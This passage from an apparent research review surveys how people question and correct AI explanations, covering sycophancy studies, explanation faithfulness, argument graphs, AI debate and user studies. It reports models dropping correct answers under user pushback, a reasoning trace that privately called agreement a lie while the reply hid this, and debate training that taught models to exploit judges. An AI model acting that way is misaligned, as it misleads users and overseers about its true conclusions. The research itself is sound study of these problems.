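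Across ten of the models, a model's rank under one kind of pressure barely predicted its rank under the other. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts under either. The models also changed their verdicts far more on scenarios where their answers had already been inconsistent. The scenarios have no agreed right answers, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.

Even an objection without content can lead a model to abandon a correct answer to a factual question. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models on questions that each had answered correctly both before and after the answer options were swapped. After an objection without content, Gemma 2 changed 0.8 percent of its answers, Mistral 10.7 percent and Llama 3.1 38.6 percent. Naming an alternative answer usually has a larger effect than expressing doubt, according to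 the research reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

A plausible but wrong reason may be worse still. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of suggesting a wrong answer. In one, the suggestion came with a justification that a language model had written when it made the same mistake. This reduced performance by 34 percent on average, compared with 11 and 7 percent for the other two. It is the closest of these tests to a counter-explanation. A model that is open to good reasons from a person also has to distinguish them from bad reasons that are well written.

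### What reduces the damage?

A model that never changed its answer would have no sycophancy and would be useless in an interactive explanation loop. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, therefore measured both the right answers that models abandoned and the wrong answers that they repaired. The user's only objection was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If a model starts with accuracy a, repairs a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

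Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

The objection helps overall if a is below c/(c + k).

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, started with about 66 percent of its answers right. With replies limited to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), it corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong answers but abandoned 8.4 percent of its right ones. Accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2 percent and abandoned 13.6 percent, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The longer replies gave the model room to find more of its own mistakes, and the additional corrections outnumbered the additional right answers it abandoned.

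The formula also explains why an objection can hurt a more accurate model. OLMo 2, another open model, answered 76.6 percent of a set of science questions correctly, slightly above its break-even point of 74.2 percent. Its estimated accuracy fell by 1.2 points after the objection, although this too could be chance.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found a less encouraging result for short factual answers: empty challenges made models abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. This may be partly because a model can rework a chain of reasoning but has little to rework in a name or a date. Lee's models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights, and received no actual reason to reconsider.

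Attempts to suppress sycophancy directly have had mixed results. In Lee's tests with short replies, instructing Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect. Steering the model's internal activity reduced abandoned answers from 6.1 percent to zero, but it also reduced repairs from 13.8 to 1.5 percent, so the model had become less likely to change its answers even when it should. Training may be more promising. Lee cites 2023 work by Wei and colleagues that reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on simple synthetic examples.

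People also need to be able to tell whether the model has given way, and its reply doesn't always make this clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which includes a study with 300 crowdworkers, finds that models often obscure their disagreement with false claims by phrasing it affirmatively. The wording of the disagreement was related to how well it corrected people's beliefs. In one of Lee's tests, OLMo 2 opened about 80 percent of its replies with a concession but abandoned only 19.7 percent of its right answers. Someone who reads only the opening "you're right" may misunderstand what the model concluded.

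### How long does a correction last?

A typed objection becomes part of the text the model reads before its next reply. It doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect normally ends with the conversation. In the test of the intelligibility protocol, each case had its own session and context. A chemist who objected to a step in one synthesis plan might therefore have to raise the same objection with the next molecule.

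Software can carry a correction into later conversations by storing a note about it and adding the note to the prompt. Like Steinmann and colleagues' memory for image models, this takes effect immediately and is easy to undo, but it may help less than retraining would when new cases differ from the stored ones. The software also has to retrieve the note in the right cases, and the model has to apply it properly.

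To train a language model on written feedback, developers have to convert people's comments into examples. They might have the model rewrite an answer in response to a comment, then check the new version and add it to the training data. The resulting change in the weights affects every later user and can affect behaviour that nobody commented on. For example, one training set used in *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) consists of empathetic dialogues that are meant to teach warmth but make models more sycophantic.

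In PEIRS, the pathology system, each correction became a lasting, explicit rule. Baskar and colleagues treat every correction as a refutation by the pathologist, followed by a revision and a ratification. After about 120 working days of these exchanges, the system had grown to 950 rules and gave the right conclusion for the right reasons about 92 percent of the time. A PEIRS rule applies whenever its conditions are true, but putting a correction in a language model's prompt or training the model on it does not guarantee that the model will apply it in every relevant case.

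Rago and Martinez's settings suggest that a model can accept corrections fairly readily within one conversation, but that a correction to a shared model needs independent checking. Models often agree with mistaken users, so a model's agreement is poor evidence that the correction is right.

### Was the stated reason the real one?

Even a correct objection may not change a model's answer if the model's stated reason had no influence on that answer. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but gives a short employment history as the reason. If the applicant shows that the employment history is wrong, the model may apologise, give another reason and still recommend refusal.

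Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One way to check is to change the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes. The applicant could submit the same application with a longer employment history, in a new conversation so that the earlier exchange doesn't influence the answer. If the model still recommends refusal, employment history alone didn't decide the answer.

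Tang and colleagues found a mismatch between models' replies and their reasoning traces, the working text that some models produce before they reply. When models abandoned a correct position, the trace still contained it in 50 to 89 percent of the cases analysed. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in at turn 12. In its trace, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

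Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. The traces can't establish this, because a trace is also generated text and may not show what caused the reply. Still, a person who saw only the reply would think their argument had convinced the model.

Huang and Zhang placed either a bare verdict or a verdict with the model's own rationale in the conversation, then had the user object. The rationale reduced the effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful deliberation but gave no argument, provided much of the same protection. Removing the argument made little difference, which raises doubt about whether the answer depended heavily on it. On arithmetic questions, a derivation placed in the conversation could protect a wrong answer as well as a right one.

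Guo and colleagues tried to train models to explain themselves faithfully. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "Hint: A". If the model answered A with the hint and B without it, the faithful explanation was that removing the hint would change the answer to B. Guo and colleagues collected such explanations from the original model and trained it to produce them, using the loss

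L = −log p(explanation) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the recorded explanation. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the model's answers differ more from those of the original model, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

The answers still drifted somewhat. For example, the trained model might now answer B with or without the hint, so the recorded explanation would be out of date. When the model's old and new behaviour required different explanations, it usually gave the one that matched its new behaviour rather than the one it was trained on. It did so in 79 percent of these cases for the hints, 82 percent for judgments about people's conduct and 63 percent for refusals of requests. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, and it disappeared when they removed the second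 term.

Coupling seems to depend on whether the training explanations stay mostly true of the model as it changes. Guo and colleagues controlled the share of true explanations by regenerating them throughout training. Coupling appeared when at least 70 percent were true and disappeared at 60 percent. Explanations from a different model, Llama 3.1, also produced coupling, but the accuracy of Qwen's explanations of itself fell from 88 to 69 percent.

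Some evidence suggests that the answers and explanations share an internal cause. Guo and colleagues copied internal activity from one prompt into another and measured how this changed the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second term.

This matters for the last step of the loop, because an explanation that still describes the old model wouldn't show whether the correction had worked. Guo and colleagues also trained models on other material at the same time, including the empathetic dialogues. The models' explanations tracked the resulting changes in behaviour, even though the models had no new explanations to learn from.

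However, each model learned only one narrow task, and its explanations only had to predict how removing or changing one known cue would affect its answer. Explaining a diagnosis or a synthesis plan is much harder. The experiments also started from changes in behaviour and looked at what happened to the explanations, whereas a person in an explanation loop starts by disputing the explanation. The experiments did not test whether correcting an explanation would also change the model's behaviour.

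## Can a debate serve as an explanation that a person can challenge?

A language model can state a reason that had no influence on its answer, so refuting that reason may not change the answer. One way to avoid this is to compute the answer from the arguments. A program collects reasons for and against a claim, gives each one a strength, and uses these to decide whether to accept the claim. A person who disputes a reason is then disputing part of the calculation that produced the answer.

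Researchers use the word "debate" for two different arrangements. In the first, the person is a debater who attacks the model's argument or adds a new one. In the second, two models argue and the person judges which one wins. Only the debater gives a counter-explanation in the full sense. A judge's verdict identifies the winning answer but not the faulty reason, so it is closer to the labels people provide in active learning.

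### Scoring an argument graph

A quantitative argument graph consists of claims and of links by which one claim supports or attacks another. Each claim has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. A rule then computes its final strength. A common one is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It starts with the claims that nothing supports or attacks, whose strength is simply their base score, and works towards the main claim. At each claim it combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of all the attackers into one number:

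F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

It does the same for the supporters, and a side with no arguments gets 0. If b is the base score, A the combined attack and S the combined support, the claim's final strength is

- b − b(A − S) if the attack is at least as strong as the support
- b + (1 − b)(S − A) if the support is stronger

Suppose a program has to decide whether a mushroom is a field mushroom, and accepts any claim with a strength above 0.5.

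| Latest argument | Combined attack | Combined support | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Program: it has a white cap and grows in a meadow (0.6) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Person: its gills are white, and a field mushroom's are pink or brown (0.8) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Program: the photograph is overexposed, so pink gills could look white (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The person's attack lowers the claim's strength to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4, and the program withdraws the identification. Its reply in the last row attacks the person's argument rather than the claim, which halves the argument's strength from 0.8 to 0.4. The program then accepts the identification again until the person answers the point about the photograph.

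The person has changed the graph but not the weights of the network that supplied the program's arguments, so the correction applies only to this case unless the software stores and reuses the objection.

The rule also doesn't determine who sets the base scores. If the program had given the person's argument 0.5 instead of 0.8, the claim's final score would have been 0.55 and the objection would have failed.

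### Language models that argue both sides

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a language model to build such graphs.

1. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes one for and one against each of these.
2. The model rates how convincing each argument is, and the ratings become the base scores.
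3. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

A person can change any base score, or add or remove arguments. In one example, the system wrongly rejects a claim because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. A user finds a fallacy in that argument and lowers its score to 0.5, which changes the claim's label to "true".

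Freedman and colleagues prove that adding an argument for the claim, or raising the score of an existing one, cannot lower the claim's strength. Likewise, adding or strengthening an argument against the claim cannot raise it. No one can guarantee this for an objection typed into an ordinary chat. However, the claim's strength may not change at all. If one attacking argument already has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 and further attacks add nothing. Freedman and colleagues mention another scoring rule that satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee.

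The guarantee also applies to mistaken corrections, so someone who lowers the score of a sound argument will reliably move the claim's score in the wrong direction. The graph responds to corrections more predictably than a language model, which tends to agree with people in unpredictable ways, but somebody still has to decide whose scores to accept.

The best versions of this method were about as accurate on 1,500 claims as the same models reasoning step by step. Freedman and colleagues planned studies with people but did not include any, so these tests don't show whether users would find the weak argument in a graph or choose sensible scores.

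### When the person has a graph too

*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) models a machine and a person who initially disagree about whether to accept a claim. Each has a private graph of arguments about the claim, and they take turns adding supports or attacks to a shared graph. Each side adopts the other's arguments into its private graph but chooses its own base scores for them. The exchange succeeds when both sides reach the same verdict.

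The strongest argument isn't always the best one to use. In one example, the machine gives a claim a score of 0.336 and the person gives it 0.712. The person has two arguments that the machine lacks. The stronger, at 0.6, attacks the machine's main objection, but another argument supports that objection, so the machine's score for the claim rises only to 0.42. The weaker, at 0.5, supports a point for the claim that the machine had already partly accepted. Using it raises the score to 0.546, which resolves the disagreement.

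Rago and colleagues simulated 1,000 exchanges for each of several ways of arguing. The table shows how many ended in agreement and how often the agreement was on the machine's original verdict.

| How the machine argues | Base score it gives the person's arguments | Agreement reached (%) | On the machine's verdict (% of agreements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists up to four reasons, and the person doesn't reply | – | 8.6 | 100 |
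| Uses its strongest argument each turn | 0 | 18.8 | 79.3 |
| Uses its strongest argument each turn | 0.5 | 42.2 | 31.5 |
| Uses its strongest argument each turn | 1 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Uses the argument it expects to have most effect | 0.5 | 48.4 | 41.5 |

The first row resembles an ordinary one-shot explanation, and it rarely led to agreement. The simulation generated the graphs and scores at random, so no verdict was right or wrong and the results measure only agreement. The machine that accepted everything it was told reached agreement most often, mainly by adopting the other side's position. The "revise" tag of the intelligibility protocol has the same weakness. Rago and colleagues also assume that somebody has already turned the model's reasoning into a graph, and doing that is a large part of the problem.

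After adding several arguments, people may want to know which one changed the result. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) defines this for graphs in which two conclusions compete, and the idea also works for a single claim with a threshold. Suppose a person attacks the original mushroom identification with both the white gills (0.8) and an unpleasant smell (0.3). Its strength falls from 0.8 to 0.37. The gills alone would have lowered it to 0.4, and the smell alone only to 0.65. The argument about gills is therefore enough to overturn the identification, and withdrawing it would restore the identification even if the argument about smell remained. Kampik and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation. It could help people see what their correction did, which is the last step of the loop, but so far the work consists of theory, simple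 examples and software.

### Debates about what an image shows

An image classifier has no written arguments, so researchers have to construct them. *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (2022) sets up a game between two artificial players. In one example, the classifier has labelled a picture "cat", and one player argues for "cat" while the other argues for "dog". Each supports its claim with features shown as regions of the picture. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, each learns to present evidence the other left out. The debate can therefore reveal ambiguous regions as well as those that favour the classifier's answer.

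Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, combine this game with argument graphs and drop the assumption that both sides agree on what counts as an attack. In their example, one agent mentions pineapple as a reason to avoid a pizzeria, and the other takes it as a reason to go. In tests with two types of classifier and two datasets, Kori and colleagues found these debates more faithful to the classifier than conventional explanations.

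But no person takes part in these debates. The players also argue through a surrogate, a second model trained to imitate the classifier, so a viewer's objection could change the debate without changing the classifier. Weld and Bansal described the same problem with simplified explanations in general. *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025) instead makes the collaboration between agents part of the classifier.

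### The person as judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that debate could help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Developers can use the verdicts to train the models. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so honest debaters should tend to win.

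*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on debate. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see, and debate then worked better than a single adviser. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates also helped weaker AI judges in this situation. Kenton and colleagues found that when no text was hidden, AI judges did not consistently answer better with a debate than alone. Debate may therefore help mainly by giving judges information they lack.

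Carro and colleagues used pairs of statements, one true and one false, instead of hidden text. The pairs covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the policy restricted an existing market; according to the false one, it supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably choose the false statement. About half the participants held a correct general belief about their topic, and the rest held a mistaken one.

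Each participant chose one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one of the statements and the participant could ask it questions. Across all conditions, 507 people took part.

| Condition | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
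| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |
| Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Debate, with group votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | 0.028 |

People who read a debate corrected many more mistakes than they introduced. The single adviser made people more confident but not more accurate, which is arguably worse than having no effect. People's confidence after a debate was also informative about their accuracy, as 74 percent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3 percent overall.

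The advantage of debate over the adviser is less certain. The percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers from 92 people after a debate and 39 from 80 after the adviser, and a simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.25. The debate group improved much more, but it started well below the 50 percent that guessing would produce, so it had more room to improve. The adviser was as likely to be given the false statement as the true one, so people who believed it would have scored about 50 percent. A real adviser should be right more often than that, but the comparison is still useful for judging how well people can resist a misleading model.

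The AI judges answered the same kind of question before and after reading a debate.

| AI judge | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The paper's title overstates the contrast with people. Most of these models were far more accurate before the debate than people were after it, probably because their training data included the facts, so they had less to gain. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a correct or mistaken general belief, like those the human participants held, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3 to 60.1 percent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9. Claude Sonnet 4 still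 did not improve. Debate can help some AI judges, but it is hard to predict which ones.

### What a clinician can change in a debate among agents

Some medical systems simulate a meeting of specialists, with a language-model agent in each role. Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Within the MDT Room*, asked eight clinicians, one of them a veterinarian, to try an existing system of this kind on cases of rare disease. All eight had trouble following which agent had used which evidence. Seven found disagreements hard to spot because conflicting opinions appeared in neighbouring paragraphs of the transcript, whereas a dissenting colleague in a real meeting would interrupt. Six wanted to step in when the reasoning went wrong, but the agents produced text too quickly. By the time a clinician noticed a misread test, the agents had already based further suggestions on the error.

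Kuai and colleagues designed MDTRoom, an interactive workspace, to address these complaints. The clinician can inspect the patient data each agent used and the steps it took from that data to a diagnosis. The display also marks where agents agree and disagree. The clinician can pause or stop an individual agent, guide its reasoning, or give a laboratory result to only one agent. Afterwards, the system keeps the earlier discussion and highlights what the intervention changed.

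This makes the clinician a participant as well as a judge and covers every step of an interactive explanation loop. The new information goes into the agents' prompts, so the update applies to the current case. In a user study, Kuai and colleagues found that the system improved understanding of the agents' reasoning, increased engagement and reduced mental effort. These results do not show whether clinicians reached better diagnoses.

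*Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents DxChain, a system in which AI agents debate ambiguous diagnoses. An "angel" agent collects the evidence for a proposed diagnosis, and a "devil" agent looks for contrary evidence, logical errors and overlooked alternatives. An AI judge then keeps, modifies or discards the diagnosis. Lv and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier systems on two sets of hospital records, but the clinician takes no part in the debate. The results from Carro and colleagues also give some reason to check how well the chosen judge responds to arguments before relying on it.

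### Persuasive arguments and real reasons

One objection to debate is that it rewards whatever persuades the judge, true or not. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who argue that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved models' mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge.

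Their panels of AI judges, which discussed each debate before giving a final answer, add to this concern. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Judges who share blind spots seem to be a particular risk.

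Supporters of debate can reply that a single adviser has the same incentive to persuade and no opponent to expose its mistakes. Some evidence supports them. Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive led to more accurate verdicts, at least when the debaters had information the judge lacked. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than training on an AI judge's ratings alone. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success.

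A second objection is that the arguments may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They clearly did not in the debates that people judged, because both debaters were the same model and the researchers told each copy which statement to defend. The transcript can help a judge decide which statement is right, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered or why. Such a transcript may be enough for supervision, where the aim is a correct verdict, but not for someone who wants to find and correct a model's reasons.

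Argument graphs do better here, because the final verdict follows from the scores and links that the person sees. But the scores come from a neural network, without an explanation, and the most important one may be the claim's base score. Freedman and colleagues tested graphs with a base score chosen by the model and graphs with a neutral base score of 0.5. The table shows the accuracy in percent for graphs with one supporting and one attacking argument.

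| Claims and model | Step-by-step reasoning | Graph, model's own base score | Graph, neutral base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 79 | 81 | 74 |
| General reasoning, GPT-4o mini | 75 | 74 | 66 |
| Medical exam questions, GPT-4o mini | 72 | 71 | 62 |
| Medical exam questions, GPT-4o | 85 | 83 | 74 |

When the base score is neutral, the verdict depends only on the arguments, and accuracy drops by 7 to 9 points. Much of the model's information about a claim therefore enters the graph as a single number, with no argument to support it. A high base score can also keep a wrong answer accepted despite an objection. If the program had given the mushroom identification a base score of 0.9, the objection about the gills would have lowered the score only to 0.72, and the program would still have accepted the identification. The person could overwrite the 0.9 but could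 not dispute the reason for it, because the program has given none.

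## Do people understand a model better when they can question and correct it?

A person's understanding of a model can change independently of the model's accuracy, so experiments need to test understanding directly.

### Two ways to test understanding

To test understanding, some researchers ask people how the system works, for example which words led a filter to put a message in a particular folder. Others ask people to predict the model's output for a new or altered input. Simulatability is how well an explanation helps people make such predictions, and counterfactual simulatability is the term for altered inputs.

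Prediction tests need a comparison condition without explanations, because people can often predict a model's output by working out the right answer themselves. For example, someone who sees a photograph of a cat will guess that an accurate classifier outputs "cat".

Asking people whether they feel they understand a model is much easier than testing whether they do, but their answers are a poor guide. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data. Only two clearly helped people predict the model. LIME helped on the tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped in the counterfactual tests, where people predicted the model's output after a change to the input. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them. For example, an applicant who reads that a model refused a loan because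 of "income and credit history" may feel well informed but be unable to say whether earning another 5,000 a year would change the decision.

### People who corrected a text classifier

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) reports an early experiment in which real people corrected a model and the model updated in response. In explanatory debugging, the system explains its predictions and the user corrects it by changing the explanation. The prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages about hockey and baseball into two folders. It uses naive Bayes, like the spam filter that misjudged Anna Berg.

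For each message, EluciDebug displays the words that influenced the prediction, the sizes of the two folders (a larger folder is more likely to get the next message) and the classifier's confidence. A separate chart lists every word the classifier uses, and it starts with only ten. Users can add or remove words, drag a word's bar to change its importance, label messages and undo changes to the words. The classifier updates immediately. Arrows mark each rise or fall in confidence, and a grey background marks predictions that have changed.

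Dragging a bar changes the classifier's estimate of how often a word w occurs in a folder c:

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F over all words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and p is the number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey messages, and "ice" accounts for three of these. The estimate for "ice" is then 4/50, or 0.08. If the baseball messages also contain 40 occurrences but no "ice", the estimate there is 0.02, so the word multiplies the odds of hockey by 4. If a user drags the hockey bar up until p is 9, the estimate rises to 12/58, or about 0.21, and the word multiplies the odds by about 10. F may grow when the user labels more messages, so EluciDebug increases p in proportion to keep the correction from losing its effect.

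Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. It started with five labelled messages per folder and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants used the full system, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

Afterwards, all the participants took a written test about a new classifier that had learned from three short messages on swimming and tennis. They had to say how it would classify 12 more messages, and why. Each classification depended on a single factor, which was either an obvious word, a word with no evident link to the topic, or the sizes of the folders. The researchers graded only the reasons, without knowing which version of the system a participant had used.

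| Average result | Labels only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Test score (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| – obvious words (out of 8) | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| – less obvious words (out of 8) | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| – folder sizes (out of 8) | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the classifier's selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| – gain per action (percentage points) | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| F1 with all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
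| – gain per action (percentage points) | 0.65 | 0.97 |

F1 is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and misses.

The full system raised the test score by 52 percent, and about three quarters of the difference came from the less obvious words. However, only participants who had used the full system received a chart of the new classifier's important words during the test. Part of the gain may therefore come from their ability to read such a chart, which is useful but isn't the same as understanding the classifier better in general. Most people in both groups got none of the questions about folder sizes right, although the full system had explained this factor for every message. Perhaps they paid more attention to the words because those were what they could adjust.

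Each action by a user of the full system improved the classifier by up to twice as much as an action by the other group. But the other group labelled almost four times as many messages, and a classifier trained on all the words in those messages ended up more accurate. Correcting reasons seems most useful when labelled examples are scarce. Participants did not find correcting reasons more demanding than labelling, and they rated the full system as more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6).

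The experiment can't separate the effect of reading explanations from the effect of correcting them, because the same group did both. People with higher test scores tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). A third group that could read the explanations without changing anything would have helped separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues included such a group in their study of editable decision trees, but that group had to predict a different model.

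### Questions to a model that stays the same

Several experiments let people question a model but not correct it. In *TalkToModel*, Slack and colleagues (2022) built a system that answers typed questions about a model. A language model translates each question into a command, the software runs it, and a template turns the result into a reply. The researchers compared the system with a dashboard that offered similar information through menus and charts. Participants used both to answer multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, such as whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for patient 49.

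| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| 45 health workers: questions attempted (%) | 74.7 | 86.2 |
| 45 health workers: correct when attempted (%) | 66.1 | 91.8 |
| 13 machine-learning professionals: questions attempted (%) | 73.8 | 93.9 |
| 13 machine-learning professionals: correct when attempted (%) | 62.5 | 100 |

The health workers' score rose from about 49 to 79 percent, with skipped questions counted as wrong, and their median time per question fell from 159 to 76 seconds. But participants had the tool in front of them as they answered, so the test measured how easily they could find a fact about the model. Someone who can find the answer for one patient may still be unable to predict the model's result for another. Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features, which took several steps to answer there.

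*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced TalkToModel's translation step and templates with a single language model that calls the same explanation tools. In a study with 30 participants, people using it completed their tasks more accurately and in fewer turns. Since the explanation tools were the same, the improvement came from an easier conversation. In separate tests, 6 to 9 percent of SimXAI's replies were not fully supported by the tool's output, a problem that fixed templates largely avoid.

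Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, tested people after the conversation had ended. Their 120 participants saw five pictures for which three image classifiers gave identical answers, and had to use only the classifiers' explanations to choose the one that would be most accurate on new pictures. For example, a classifier that relies on a cat's head and body is likely to be more accurate than one that relies on the background. Half the participants then chatted about a different picture with a human expert they thought was an AI system. The others spent 15 minutes reading the explanation of that picture. Everyone then repeated the original test.

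| Explanation method and group | Correct choices, before → after (%) | Self-rated understanding, before → after (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38 → 53 | 4.0 → 5.3 |
| LIME, reading | 37 → 40 | 4.6 → 4.6 |
| GradCAM, conversation | 82 → 92 | 4.2 → 5.4 |
| GradCAM, reading | 81 → 79 | 4.1 → 4.4 |

Conversation helped with both methods, but rereading did not. The last column also shows that feeling informed is weak evidence of understanding. After the conversation, people rated their understanding of LIME and GradCAM almost equally, but they chose correctly 53 percent of the time with LIME and 92 percent with GradCAM, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

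The conversations also included information the readers never received. Many participants asked what a deep-learning model is or how the explanation method works, and a good written introduction might have helped them just as much. Because a human expert wrote the replies, the study shows what a good conversation can achieve, not what a given chatbot would.

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) controlled for the amount of information. They asked 200 lay people to predict the output of a model that estimates income.

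1. Participants predicted the model's output for several people, using only their intuition.
2. They then studied further cases. One group chose prepared questions and received the answers in a chat window, while the other got all the answers at once in a written report. After each case, participants predicted the output for an altered version of it.
3. Finally, they repeated the initial predictions without any help.

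The chat group understood the model significantly better (p < 0.004), although both groups had access to the same explanations. This is the clearest evidence here that being able to ask questions helps in itself, perhaps because people can take in one answer at a time and skip what they don't need. In an earlier test, *InterroLang* (Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) let people see more explanations over several turns until they were ready to guess the model's prediction. However, the six participants were four of the paper's authors and two students.

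The model stayed the same in all these experiments, so they can't show whether correcting a model teaches people anything beyond what they learn by questioning it, or whether people keep up with a model that changes.

### From static explanations to editable ones

EQUAS, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, spent three and a half years on explanations for systems that mostly answer questions about images. Its retrospective, *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021), reports that static explanations had a limited but mostly positive effect.

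In one experiment, about 400 people predicted whether a system would answer particular questions correctly. About half of them first read a short description of when the system tends to fail, which said, for instance, that it is almost always wrong when it has to read letters or numbers. Those who read the description were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for the others. The effect was statistically significant but small, even though the researchers had written the description by hand after exploring the system's mistakes.

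Explanations helped more when the aim was to teach people to tell similar bird species apart. Participants' accuracy on new pictures was 71.1 percent without explanations, 74.3 percent with GradCAM highlighting and 78.8 percent with explanations that compared the distinguishing parts of two birds. This shows that a model's explanations can help people learn a task, though people may not learn how the model works.

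The team then turned to explanations that people could edit because, according to the preprint of *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, many other teams in the same DARPA programme were getting better results when users interacted with explanations. The team's own early results were weak. In one test, people tried to improve a detector for a new type of aircraft by choosing one of five features to count strongly against a match. They chose a helpful feature 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random choice, but their mistakes did so much damage that F1 changed by only 0.006 on average.

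Ferguson and colleagues also noticed that users formed and acted on their own imperfect ideas of how the system worked, but did not measure whether editing made those ideas more accurate. Their claim that interaction makes explanations considerably more useful is therefore better read as a direction for research than as a result of these experiments.

### Do language models' explanations help people predict them?

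Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with GPT-4 and 28 volunteers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation, then with it.

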